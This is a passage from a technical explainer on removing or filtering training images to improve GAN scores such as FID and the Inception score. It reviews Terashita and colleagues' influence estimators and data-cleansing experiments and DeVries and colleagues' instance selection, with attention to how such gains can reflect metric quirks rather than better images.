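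Removing training images leaves fewer ways to exploit a score than editing pixels or training on FID. The generator still learns from real photographs through its ordinary loss, which does not reward a better FID, so it is unlikely to learn the kind of noise that Alfarra's team constructed. But deletion can change the mix of subjects and backgrounds, reduce variety, or favour photographs with particular traces of resizing or compression. In this respect it is more like selecting generated faces than attacking pixels. Unlike selecting faces, deletion can also improve the images the generator produces, for example by removing wolves labelled "husky".

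If the full training set is also the reference set and a generator reproduces it perfectly, FID is already zero apart from sampling error, so deleting training images cannot lower it. Deletion can lower FID only when the generator makes errors. Removing mislabelled wolves corrects an error, while removing bow ties because the generator makes too many of them only offsets one and leaves the underlying fault in place. FID can fall by the same amount in both cases. Matching the real data does not set an upper limit on the Inception score, which can rise above its value for real photographs.

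Deletion is also a weaker form of optimisation than the others because it usually involves far fewer adjustments. The face selection took about 100,000 rounds, each with an exact calculation of how every weight affected FID. Removing training images requires estimating their effects, and checking each estimate requires retraining the generator. Repeated rounds of deletion, or a search through many candidate sets, would optimise the score more strongly. Barratt and Sharma warn that even using the Inception score to choose between models, or to decide when to stop training, optimises it indirectly. They expected the effect across the field to become significant only over a long time.

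Weak optimisation limits the damage, but it doesn't make a small gain trustworthy. Matching faces on their most likely ImageNet class lowered FID by 11%, with no sign that the faces were better. If deleting some photographs lowered FID by 3%, a much smaller shift in the mix of classes such as hats, seat belts and bow ties could explain all of it.

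## How the effect of one training image on a score is estimated

Deleting a training image, retraining the GAN and computing the score again shows whether that image harms the score. Doing this for each of 50,000 images would take 50,000 training runs. In 2021, Terashita and colleagues published a method that estimates the result for every image from a single run, and they extended it in 2025.

They define an image's influence on a metric as

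$$\Delta E_{-j} = E(\varphi_{-j}) - E(\varphi)$$

Here $E$ is the score, $\varphi$ is the generator's weights after training on all the images, and $\varphi_{-j}$ is its weights after the same training without image $j$. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches and random noise, so they differ only in whether image $j$ is included. Image $j$ is harmful if its influence on the Inception score is positive or its influence on FID is negative.

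### From the discriminator to the generator

Leaving a training image out of a batch slightly changes the discriminator's weights at the end of that step. At the next step, the discriminator gives the generator slightly different feedback, so the generator's weights change too. The generator then makes different images, which change the discriminator again, and so on until training ends.

To follow these changes, let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of both networks, and let $\Delta\theta_t$ be the difference that removing image $j$ has made to them by step $t$. Then

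$$\Delta\theta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta J_t)\,\Delta\theta_t + s_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. The term $s_t$ is the direct effect of leaving the image out at step $t$, and it applies only to the discriminator. $J_t$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how a small change in any weight would alter the gradient used to update each weight. The image's effect reaches the generator through the block of this matrix that links the discriminator's weights to the generator's gradient. Earlier methods for classifiers had no such block because they dealt with a single network.

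The last step converts the change in weights into a change in the score:

$$\Delta E_{-j} \approx \nabla E \cdot \Delta\theta_T$$

The gradient $\nabla E$ measures how much the score changes when each of the generator's weights changes slightly. To compute it, the program works back from the score, through the pixels of the generated images, to the weights. The score must therefore vary smoothly with the pixels, as IS and FID do. Precision and recall are based on counts, which stay constant and then jump as the pixels change, so the method can't use them directly.

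### A worked example

Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the discriminator is $D(x) = ax$, with one weight $a$. The generator outputs $b + z$, where $b$ is its only weight and the noise $z$ averages zero. As in a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator tries to make its average output higher on real data than on generated data, while the generator tries to raise the discriminator's output on generated data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a training mean of $\bar{x}$, the updates are

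$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,(\bar{x} - b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,a_t$$

One of the 1,000 training values is 3. Leaving it out of one update lowers $a$ by $0.1 \times 3/1000 = 0.0003$. The generator has not changed yet, but one step later $b$ is lower by $0.1 \times 0.0003 = 0.00003$.

Suppose the score is the squared difference between $b$ and the mean of held-out real data, and that mean is 1. (FID for a single feature would change by the same amount, since moving $b$ doesn't affect the spread.) If $b$ is 1.2, the score's gradient is $2 \times (1.2 - 1) = 0.4$, so removing the training value 3 changes the score by $0.4 \times (-0.00003) = -0.000012$. The removal reduces the error, so the value counts as harmful, because it was pulling the generator's output up when it was already too high. If $b$ were 0.8, the gradient would be −0.4 and the same value would count as helpful.

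The effect also depends on when training stops, because the parameters in this game circle the solution, as they tend to in simple GANs. The downward shift in $b$ grows for about 16 steps, then shrinks, and by the 32nd step it has become an upward shift.

In their definition, Terashita and his co-authors drop the removed image's term from the discriminator's average but still divide by the original number of images, which in the example is equivalent to replacing the value with zero. Removing a value of 0.5 would therefore also lower $b$ slightly, and the value would look harmful even though it is below the held-out mean. If the training mean was 1 and the program averaged over the remaining 999 values instead, removing 0.5 would raise $b$, and the value would look helpful. Both versions put the values in the same order, so an image's rank is more trustworthy than the sign of its influence.

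### Two estimators

Terashita and colleagues compare two ways of carrying out this calculation. The iterative estimator follows the whole of training. The program saves the weights at every step and then works backwards, starting with the vector $u = \nabla E$. At each step it multiplies $u$ by the direct effect of leaving out the image, adds the result to a running total, and updates the vector:

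$$u \leftarrow u - \eta J_t^{\top} u$$

The vector $u$ is the same for every training image, so one backward pass can score the whole dataset. The program also never has to store the Jacobian, which would have as many entries as the number of weights squared. But it does have to store the weights from every step, which would take 1.2 terabytes for 10,000 steps of a GAN with 30 million weights at four bytes each.

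The implicit estimator needs only the final weights. It assumes that training has settled and asks how far the resting point would move if the image were absent. The answer is an infinite series, which the program cuts off after $M$ terms:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} (I - \eta J_T)^m s_T$$

Memory use no longer grows with the length of training, but the method assumes that the GAN converges to a stable point near its final weights, which real GANs may not do. The one-weight example fails this condition because each step multiplies a change in the weights by about 1.005, so the terms of the series grow. Terashita's team handles such cases by adding a small multiple $\gamma$ of the identity matrix to the Jacobian. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a value they used in their tests, the factor in the example falls to 0.995 and the series converges. But the result then describes a slightly different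 game, one that penalizes large weights.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to save memory, for models with a single loss. The method updates $\Delta\theta$ alongside the weights during training, so it doesn't need to save earlier steps. But it must keep a separate copy of $\Delta\theta$ for each image or group of images being tested, so it would suit testing a few suspicious groups but not ranking 50,000 photographs.

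### Error bounds

Both estimators replace curves with straight lines, and the resulting error depends mainly on $\sigma$, the largest factor by which one training step can stretch a change in the weights. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the error of the iterative estimator after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\eta^2 L_f L_{f'}}{(1-\sigma)^2}\,(1-\sigma^{T}) + \frac{\eta^3 L_f^2 L_J}{(1-\sigma)^3}\,(1-\sigma^{2T-1})$$

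$L_f$ is the largest gradient an image can contribute to the discriminator's update, $L_{f'}$ limits how fast that gradient changes with the weights, and $L_J$ limits how fast the Jacobian changes. The bound levels off as training gets longer. The bound for the implicit estimator approaches the same limit, but has extra terms that disappear only when both training and the series are long.

$L_f$ and $L_{f'}$ are both proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ training images, so this bound is proportional to $1/N^2$, while the influence itself is roughly proportional to $1/N$. When training is stable, the relative error should therefore be smaller for larger datasets.

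If $\sigma$ is above 1, the bound for the iterative estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the implicit estimator has no guarantee. Even with $\sigma = 1.001$, the factor $\sigma^T$ reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 steps. But a large bound doesn't prove that the error is large. In the one-weight example, the estimated change in $b$ is exact at every step, because neither the Jacobian nor the gradient from a training value depends on the weights.

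Researchers disagree about how far estimates from the final weights can be trusted in deep learning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such estimates approximate the result of tracking the whole training run if training is long enough. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they match the average influence across training runs only under oversimplified conditions that real training often violates. Neither result covers GANs, in which two networks are trained with different objectives.

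### How accurate the estimates are

In 2021, Terashita and colleagues tested the iterative estimator by removing images. They trained a small GAN on 10,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 50 epochs (passes through the data). They picked 200 training images at random, estimated each one's influence on IS and FID, and then found its true influence by retraining without it. They computed IS and FID with a classifier trained on MNIST instead of the Inception network. They also ran a similar test for the log-likelihood of real data, using a simpler GAN trained on pairs of numbers. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

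They measured agreement between the estimated and true influences in two ways. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of images in the two rankings, and is 1 if all the pairs agree and 0 on average for a random order. The Jaccard index compares the 20 images with the most extreme estimated influences, ten at each end, with the 20 whose true influences are most extreme. It is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either, and would be about 0.05 by chance.

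The researchers also varied how many epochs they traced back, from 1 to 50. When they traced one epoch, both the estimate and the retraining covered only the last epoch, so the test measured the effect of removing an image at the end of training. The estimates were significantly better than a random order in every case except the Jaccard index for IS when they traced all 50 epochs. Accuracy fell as they traced more epochs, which they attribute to repeating the linear approximation at every step.

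This decline can be steep. In tests from 2025, Terashita and colleagues trained GANs on 10,000 digits for different numbers of steps (100 per epoch) and compared estimated and true influences on IS for 100 images. The table gives the average Kendall's tau over the eight of ten runs that converged. It also gives the share of image pairs that the iterative estimator ordered correctly, which would be 50% by chance.

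| Training steps | Iterative estimator | Pairs in the right order | Implicit estimator ($M = 100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 79% | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 65% | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 57% | −0.04 |

The estimator was very accurate for a GAN that had seen each image once, but such a GAN has barely started learning. After 100 epochs, it ordered each pair of images correctly only slightly more often than chance. The implicit estimator's rankings were no better than random after long training, although its error bound implies that it should do best then. Using more terms of the series didn't help. In a GAN simple enough to satisfy the assumptions, both estimators reached a tau of 1.00 after 10,000 steps, so the problem is in applying them to more realistic networks.

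In practice, these results favour tracing back only the last epoch. The estimate then covers only the effect of removing an image from that epoch, after the GAN has already learned from it in all the earlier ones.

Nobody has run this accuracy test on a large GAN. Terashita's team applied the method to StyleGAN, a much larger image generator, but left it out of the test because finding the true influences would have taken too much computation. They also had to adapt the estimator to a more complicated training procedure. They traced only a small set of added weights and ignored the image's effect on a running average that the optimiser uses to scale its updates. They report that this shortcut was accurate enough in practice.

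The accuracy tests also removed one image at a time, whereas data cleansing may remove thousands together. The linear method predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual influences. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) shows how this can fail in a classifier. When two similar training points support the same part of the boundary between classes, removing either one hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. In a GAN, two photographs of the same rare kind of fox could each look dispensable even though the generator needs at least one of them.

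### Estimation error and metric error

Suppose the method predicts that deleting a photograph of a man in a bow tie will lower FID by 0.01. If FID doesn't fall after retraining, the method made an estimation error. If FID falls by exactly 0.01 but the generated faces are no better, the estimate was correct but FID mismeasured quality, which is a metric error.

Better estimators, more memory and shorter traces reduce only the error in estimating how a training image affects the score. They could even make errors in the metric itself more damaging, because a precise estimator is better at finding training images whose removal improves the score without improving the generated images, whereas a poor one picks images almost at random and so optimises the score only weakly.

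The accuracy tests compare a predicted change in a score with the actual change in the same score, so they can't detect errors in the score itself. Terashita and his colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to improve "true" performance. They attribute the problem to current scores rather than to their estimator, which would work with any better score that varies smoothly. That is a fair defence of the estimator, but someone choosing training data today still has to use it with an existing score.

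### Whether the ranking survives a new seed

Reusing the same starting weights, batches and noise removes much of the random variation between training runs. Using the same noise to generate the images for scoring also cancels most of the sampling error, including FID's bias in small samples. The resulting ranking of training images may still hold only for that seed.

Terashita and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment with five random seeds. In one run, many of the most harmful images were 1s. In another, many were 7s and none were 4s. They called the consistency between runs moderate, and removing half of the training images changed FID by amounts ranging from −0.85 to +0.09. They found that the method tends to mark images as harmful when the generator makes too many of that kind. Different runs can overproduce different digits, so the ranking can change even if every estimate is correct.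 Likewise, in the worked example, the value 3 is harmful when $b$ is 1.2 and helpful when it is 0.8. A mislabelled image should be more consistently harmful, because its label is wrong in every run.

Terashita's team did not report the correlation between rankings from different seeds, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard did for small image classifiers. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 1,000 images, and measured each training image's influence on the loss for each of 200 test images. To find the true influence, they retrained without the image from the same starting weights. They repeated everything from different starting weights and compared the results.

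The correlation between the true influences was 0.04. The sets of the 10% most influential images overlapped by 19%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Influence functions, a standard method that uses the final weights, had a correlation of 0.02, while a method that adds up gradient similarities at several points during training had a correlation of 0.78.

A stable estimate isn't necessarily useful, since ranking images by file name would also be stable. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests, the methods least affected by starting weights were the worst at finding training images that had been tampered with. Instability may be less of a problem for GANs than the near-zero correlation for true influence suggests. The classifiers in these tests were at least 95% accurate, so removing one training image probably made very little difference, and each influence was measured on a single test image.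 FID and IS combine thousands of generated images, which could average out some of the noise.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (October 2026), which studied models that make predictions from tables of data, reports more encouraging figures. Its rankings of individual training tasks had stability scores between 0.70 and 0.85 across different seeds and stages of training, depending on the estimator. Grouping the tasks by the process that generated them raised the scores slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. The study notes that two estimators can each be stable and still disagree about which tasks matter. It measured the stability of estimates, whereas Karthikeyan and Søgaard's most worrying result concerns the true effects.

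If influence varies between runs, a single number may not describe it well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each trained model as a random draw and define influence as the change in the whole distribution of possible results. They found training examples whose removal hardly changed the average result but greatly changed its spread. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is better for someone who plans to retrain once, but someone who can retrain 20 times and keep the best model has an 88% chance of getting the larger gain by removing the second.

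Panda and colleagues measure the influence of training data by how easily one could tell from a model's results whether it had trained on that data. In the simplest case, this is the average change in the results divided by their standard deviation between runs. For the diffusion-type model that Dufour and colleagues trained repeatedly, a 0.1 improvement in FID would give an influence of about 0.23. Someone who saw the FID of one run would then guess correctly only about 55% of the time whether it had used the full training set. A single photograph would usually have a far smaller effect.

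How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to improve one trained GAN can return to a saved version from before the last epoch, remove the images that look harmful and repeat that epoch with the same random inputs. This researcher needs a ranking specific to that run. Someone who wants to publish a cleaned dataset needs to identify the images that are harmful in most runs.

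Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging influence over many versions of a model, which made the estimates much more stable in their tests. The number of runs needed depends on how strongly single runs correlate. If the correlation of 0.04 between single runs for true influence reflected a small shared effect plus independent noise in each run, researchers would have to average about 90 runs before two such averages had a correlation of 0.8. With a correlation of 0.78 between single runs, averaging two would be enough.

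## What happened when images were removed to improve a score

Removing one image shows whether an estimate is accurate, but data cleansing removes thousands at once. Terashita and colleagues did this in 2021 and 2025, and the targeted scores improved on average both times. But in some of the tests on handwritten digits, deleting images at random worked nearly as well. Most of the deleted images of digits and cats had nothing obviously wrong with them. They seem to have looked harmful because the generator was already making too many pictures like them.

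### How the experiments worked

Each experiment began with an ordinary training run. The researchers then used validation data to estimate how much each training item influenced a score, deleted the items that looked most harmful, and retrained with the same starting weights and random noise. They scored the new generator on test data and fresh noise that had played no part in the selection. The test data stayed the same no matter how many items they deleted.

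The 2021 experiments repeated only the last epoch of training, and the 2025 experiments also included repeats of the whole run. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the iterative estimator, which works back through the saved training steps.

The researchers compared their method with deleting the same number of items at random. They also tried isolation forest, a standard anomaly detection method that splits the data at random values and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Finally, they kept their estimator but measured each item's influence on the discriminator's loss instead of on a score.

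### A toy problem with planted errors

The clearest success came in 2025, on a simple problem. About 950 of the 1,000 training values came from a normal distribution centred on 1, and the rest from one centred on −2. The validation data contained only values from the first distribution, so the method had a clean target. The score was the average log-likelihood, which is high when held-out real values are probable under a smooth density fitted to the generated values.

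The method identified the planted values as harmful. Deleting the 100 most harmful values raised the score by 11.39 on the paper's scale, while deleting 100 at random lowered it by 1.07. Isolation forest did about as well, with a gain of 11.48, because the faulty values were also the unusual ones. The score-based method did better than isolation forest when the researchers deleted only 50 values, with a gain of 10.98 against 8.72, and when they deleted half of the values, with a gain of 2.49 against 1.26.

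In the 2021 version, all 50,000 training points came from the distribution the generator was supposed to learn, but Terashita and colleagues still found points whose removal helped. These lay in regions where the generator produced too many points. Deleting the most harmful 10% raised the average log-likelihood by 0.0044, compared with 0.0007 for random deletion, but deleting 40% lowered it by 0.0167.

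### Handwritten digits

The main test in both papers used 50,000 MNIST images and a small convolutional GAN. As in the accuracy tests, a classifier trained on MNIST replaced the Inception network, so the FIDs aren't comparable with FIDs computed with Inception.

The 2021 results are averages over 15 runs with different random seeds. Deleting the half of the images with the most harmful influence on IS raised IS by 0.14. Deleting the half with the most harmful influence on FID lowered FID by 0.38. Deleting the same number at random left IS unchanged and lowered FID by only 0.01.

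The table shows the average change in FID when Terashita and colleagues deleted different shares of the images and repeated the full training. Negative numbers are improvements. In 2025, three of 20 runs failed to converge, leaving 17.

| Basis for deletion | 1% deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on FID | −0.13 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.38 | +12.69 |
| Influence on IS | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.38 | +10.91 |
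| Influence on discriminator loss | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +7.31 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.34 | +5.39 |
| Isolation forest | +0.08 | +0.58 | +1.44 | +3.40 | +11.36 |

Choosing images to delete by their influence on FID clearly beat random deletion when few images were removed. With 10% deleted, FID fell by 0.32, compared with 0.06 for random deletion. With half deleted, the advantage was only 0.04, while the results of each method had a standard deviation of at least 0.40 between runs. The researchers report that their method was significantly better than random deletion, but the table supports this only for small deletions.

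The researchers suspect that random deletion helped by changing the size of the discriminator's updates. Their procedure still divides by the original batch size, so deleting half of the images roughly halves the contribution of real images to each update, which resembles lowering the learning rate. If they are right, adjusting the learning rate while keeping every image could produce part of the improvement.

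The effect of choosing which images to delete is clearer when only the last epoch is repeated. Deleting a random half of the images then lowered FID by only 0.03, while deleting the half selected by influence on FID lowered it by 0.39. Both kinds of retraining lowered FID by 0.40 on average at their best deletion rates, but results varied less between runs when only the last epoch was repeated, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.50 for full retraining. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about one in five full retrainings would end with a worse FID than if nothing had been deleted.

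Deleting the images chosen by isolation forest made FID worse at every deletion rate in both papers. On MNIST it seemed to choose digits that were hard to classify, and without them the generator matched the test images less well. The implicit estimator uses only the final weights, and its rankings had looked no better than random after long training. Deleting 10% of the images by its estimates of influence on FID raised FID by 0.93 after full retraining. Random deletion did no such harm, so the estimator must have tended to select images that the generator needed.

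### A disagreement about the discriminator's loss

The two papers reach different conclusions about the discriminator's loss. In the 2021 paper, deleting images by their influence on this loss and retraining for the last epoch improved every score, and lowered FID by up to 0.20. Terashita and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and concluded that the loss weakly measures the generator's performance. In the 2025 paper, the same kind of retraining raised FID at every deletion rate, by 0.03 to 0.50. Full retraining lowered FID by up to 0.33, but random deletion did just as well. This time they concluded that the loss is unreliable.

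A reversed sign may explain why the 2021 and 2025 results differ. In 2021, Terashita and colleagues measured influence on a loss that the discriminator minimises, and treated images with a negative influence as harmful. Deleting those images should improve the discriminator. In 2025, they describe the calculation using a quantity that the discriminator maximises, but still treat images with a negative influence as harmful. Taken literally, this rule deletes images whose absence makes the discriminator worse. The mistake may be only in the description, but the experiment may also have used the reversed rule, so the 2025 result is weak evidence against using the loss.

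### Why ordinary digits looked harmful

In the 2025 example that Terashita and colleagues examined, many of the harmful images were 1s and 7s, which the original generator produced too often. After the harmful images were removed, some of the noise vectors that had produced a 1 or a 7 gave other digits. Conversely, in the 2021 experiments, training images of 6s looked helpful when a generator failed to make 6s.

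Deletion changes this balance through the discriminator. For a given kind of image, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D = \frac{r}{r + g}$$

where $r$ and $g$ are the shares of that kind among real and generated images. Suppose that 1s make up 10% of the real images and 15% of the generated ones. The discriminator outputs $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$ for a typical 1. This is below one half, so training already pushes the generator towards making fewer 1s, but it may do so too slowly.

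Suppose someone deletes half of the 1s from the training set. Because the procedure still divides by the original number of images, $r$ falls to 0.05 and the output falls to $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. The discriminator then rates 1s as less likely to be real, so the generator's share of 1s drops faster towards 10%. If training continued until the generator matched the reduced dataset, the share would fall to about 5%, which is too low. The deletion therefore helps only because the generator has not yet learned the right proportions.

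In this example, the deleted images were "harmful" because one generator's output was imbalanced, not because the images were defective. If someone published the reduced dataset, another generator trained on it could produce too few 1s.

On their employer's website, Terashita and colleagues illustrate harmful data with a picture of a dog labelled as a cat. That mistake would harm a classifier or a class-conditional generator. But the GANs in these experiments were not given labels, so a wrong label could not have made any of the digits harmful.

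### Whether gains carried over to another score

Terashita and colleagues recognised that their method might overfit the chosen score, improving it at the expense of something else. To check, they used one score to choose which images to remove and another to evaluate the new generator.

On MNIST, removing images to improve IS also improved FID, and vice versa. In 2021, deleting half of the images based on their influence on IS lowered FID by 0.36, almost as much as selecting by FID itself. Selecting by FID raised IS by 0.10, compared with 0.14 when selecting by IS. Terashita and colleagues highlighted this pattern in their conference slides for the 2021 paper. In 2025, with full retraining, selecting by FID raised IS by at most 0.09, and selecting by IS raised it by at most 0.08.

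The check makes it unlikely that the method was exploiting a quirk in just one score's formula. But both scores depended on the same classifier. IS used its ten outputs, and FID used 128 features from the layer just before them. If the classifier was insensitive to some flaw in how a digit was drawn, neither score would reflect it.

Both scores also depend on the mix of digits. Suppose the classifier identifies every generated digit with certainty, 1s make up 15% of the output, and the other nine digits share the rest equally. The Inception score is then 9.88, and it would rise to 10 if the generator made all ten digits equally often. This gain of 0.12 is close to the largest average gain in either paper, but it doesn't require any digit to be better drawn. FID would probably improve too, because the average features would move closer to those of real digits.

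Still, making each digit at the right rate is a useful improvement in a generator, because the digit is the subject of the picture, unlike the bow ties that affected FID for generated faces. But the improvement is in variety, and it would do little for someone who wanted more realistic digits.

### Cats from a larger generator

In the 2025 paper, Terashita and colleagues also tested a version of StyleGAN already trained to generate human faces. They adapted it to cats by training only a small set of added weights on 3,336 photographs for 50 epochs. They used another 1,111 photographs for validation and a further 1,111 for testing. This time they computed FID with the standard Inception network.

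Inception has 2,048 features, and 1,111 photographs are too few to estimate how that many features vary together. The researchers therefore added a mirror image of each photograph, which brought each set to 2,222 images. This solved the mathematical problem, but a mirrored cat photograph adds little new information, so the FIDs probably still contain a lot of sampling error.

Because the experiment took so much computation, they ran it only once, with deletion rates from 0.1% to 90%. Choosing which images to delete by their influence on FID gave the best test FID of all the methods, whether they repeated all of training or only the last epoch. The last-epoch gains were small because StyleGAN's final generator is a running average of its weights during training. Each of the roughly 417 updates in an epoch replaces only 0.1% of the average, so about two thirds of the final average still comes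 from earlier epochs.

Many of the photographs that looked harmful showed yellow striped cats, which were common in the training set. Many of the helpful ones showed rarer kinds, such as cats without stripes and seal point cats, which have pale bodies and dark faces and ears. After cleansing, some noise vectors that had produced striped yellow cats produced unstriped ones, and one that had produced a grey cat produced a seal point. The other methods caused few such changes or none. The researchers explain this as they explain the surplus of 1s and 7s, but they don't report how often the generator made each kind of cat.

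To check for overfitting, the researchers measured density, which reflects fidelity, and coverage, which reflects variety. For each method, they used the deletion rate with the best FID on the validation photographs. With no images deleted, density was 0.738 and coverage was 0.696. The table shows how much each method changed these scores.

| Basis for deletion | Change in density | Change in coverage |
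|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.034 | −0.005 |
| Isolation forest | +0.052 | −0.003 |
| Influence on FID, implicit estimator | +0.084 | +0.006 |
| Influence on FID, iterative estimator | +0.040 | +0.021 |

We can learn little about the selection from the rise in density, because random deletion produced 85% of it. The rise in coverage is more interesting because Terashita and colleagues had expected deletion to improve quality but reduce variety, and random deletion slightly reduced coverage. Variety instead increased with their iterative estimator, as we would expect if deletion shifts the generator from common cats to rare ones.

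The gain in coverage is small, however. An increase of 0.021 means the generated images covered about 23 more of the 1,111 test photographs, and about 29 more than with random deletion. If each generator had been tested on a fresh set of 1,111 photographs, chance would typically have changed each count by about 15. Using the same photographs for both generators should cancel some of this variation.

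The other three methods changed coverage by no more than 0.006, or about seven photographs, which suggests that the larger gain was not just chance. But all of these generators shared the same starting weights and random noise, so their results may vary less than results from different seeds would. The researchers call the improvement significant, but a single run can't show whether it would happen again. Density and coverage also use the same Inception features as FID, so they can't detect flaws that those features miss.

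A similar test with StyleGAN2, a newer version of the generator, gave mixed but generally supportive results. Deleting photographs by their influence on FID and then fully retraining the model noticeably improved test FID, while deleting them at random often made it worse. Some retraining runs diverged, including those that deleted 10% and 90% of the photographs by influence on FID and one that deleted 5% at random. Anyone using the method would therefore need to check that retraining had worked.

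### What the researchers claim

Neither paper includes human ratings. In 2021, Terashita and colleagues looked at the generated digits and acknowledged that cleansing did not seem to have made individual images sharper or more realistic. They suggested that the deleted images might harm only diversity. In 2025 they reported visual improvements, but the examples they discuss mainly show changes in which digits or cats the generator makes.

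The researchers also note that FID measures only part of visual quality and responds more to textures than to object shapes. IS and coverage may have the same bias, so all three scores could improve while the shapes get worse. They add that deleting images could reduce variety in some settings, even though it increased coverage in their test.

The same procedure improved log-likelihood, IS and FID, which gives some support to their argument that it could also use a better score if researchers develop one. But they never selected images with features from one network and evaluated the result with features from another, so the experiments don't show how much of each gain depended on the network used to compute the score.

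## Filtering images before training: lost variety and copying

Instance selection, which DeVries and colleagues proposed in 2020, deletes unusual images before training. Data cleansing mostly deleted common kinds of image, yet both methods improved FID.

### How instance selection works

A pretrained network first converts every training image into a feature vector. A scoring function then estimates how crowded the feature space is around that vector. The program keeps the images in the most crowded regions and trains the GAN on those alone. It usually keeps a fixed percentage (the retention ratio) of each class.

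Their preferred scoring function fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the features, and gives each image its log-likelihood:

$$H(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \ln|\Sigma| + d\ln 2\pi\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. Only the first term differs between images, and it grows with an image's distance from the average, measured relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. The filter therefore deletes images far from the average even if they form a group, such as a hundred similar photographs of sleeping foxes. Another scoring function, the distance to an image's fifth-nearest neighbour, would give those photographs higher scores because they lie close together. The choice of scoring function made little difference in practice. After deleting half of ImageNet, the Gaussian version gave an FID of 12.6 and the neighbour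 version 13.1, compared with 21.4 for the full dataset.

To show that GANs struggle with sparse data, DeVries and colleagues compared 700 real images from each ImageNet class with 700 generated by a GAN already trained on ImageNet. Classes with denser features had better FIDs. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because FID's sampling error is large with so few images and grows with the spread of the features. Widely spread classes would therefore score worse even if the GAN rendered every class equally well.

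### Results at different retention ratios

The main experiment used SAGAN, a fairly small GAN, on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. The researchers trained ten copies, each on a different share of the images. The table gives most of the results, with scores for real validation images in the last row.

| Images kept | IS | FID | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.8 | 17.23 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
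| 80% | 21.6 | 13.17 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 28.0 | 10.35 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 37.1 | 9.07 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 41.9 | 9.75 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 43.3 | 12.36 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 37.2 | 19.24 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| Real images | 59.1 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Filtering out 60% of the images nearly halved FID. In a shorter test, deleting a random half made FID slightly worse, so the improvement came from which images the filter removed, not from having fewer of them.

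The best share of images to keep depends on the score. It is 20% by the Inception score, 40% by FID, and at least 90% by recall. At 40%, the generated images had higher precision and density than real validation images, which suggests that they were more typical than real photographs.

FID was also a poor indicator of the lost variety. With 20% of the images left, recall had fallen by a quarter, yet FID was still much better than for the full dataset. It became worse only at 10%. Some models trained on small subsets collapsed early, probably because the discriminator overfitted the few remaining images.

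For one class, red pandas, the researchers plotted which parts of the feature space each set of images covered. The filter had removed mainly unusual poses and viewpoints. A GAN trained on every photograph covered some regions that a GAN trained on the filtered set missed, but its pictures there often looked unrealistic. This is the best argument for filtering, since the extra variety consisted partly of failed images. The researchers also warn that the method amplifies a dataset's biases, because it may remove poorly represented kinds of image entirely, and they suggest balancing the dataset first.

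Training on filtered images also took less time. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, a larger GAN called BigGAN took 14.8 days to train on all the images and 3.7 days on half of them, using the same eight processors. FID improved from 11.5 to 9.6 and precision from 0.76 to 0.88, while recall fell from 0.66 to 0.50. The filtered model also used batches of 256 images instead of 2,048, because large batches worked badly with the reduced dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect on speed or quality.

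### Why the original images must remain the reference set

If researchers also deleted the unusual images from the reference set, they would change both the generator and the standard used to judge it. If they kept only one photograph, a generator that repeated it would match the reference set perfectly.

A less extreme case can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the original images, and the filter keeps a central group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. One generator trains on the filtered images and reproduces them exactly. Another trains on all the original images and reproduces the mean, but its standard deviation is only 1.5.

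| Reference set | Generator trained on filtered images | Generator trained on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered images | $(1-1)^2 = 0$ | $(1.5-1)^2 = 0.25$ |
| Original images | $(1-2)^2 = 1$ | $(1.5-2)^2 = 0.25$ |

The generator trained on filtered images scores better than the one trained on the original images when the filtered images are the reference set, but worse when the original images are. DeVries and colleagues kept the original images as the reference set, so their FIDs penalized lost variety.

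This precaution can't protect the Inception score, which doesn't use a reference set. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that a GAN that never sees ambiguous images won't generate them either, so a very high Inception score was to be expected.

### Filtering and scoring with the same network

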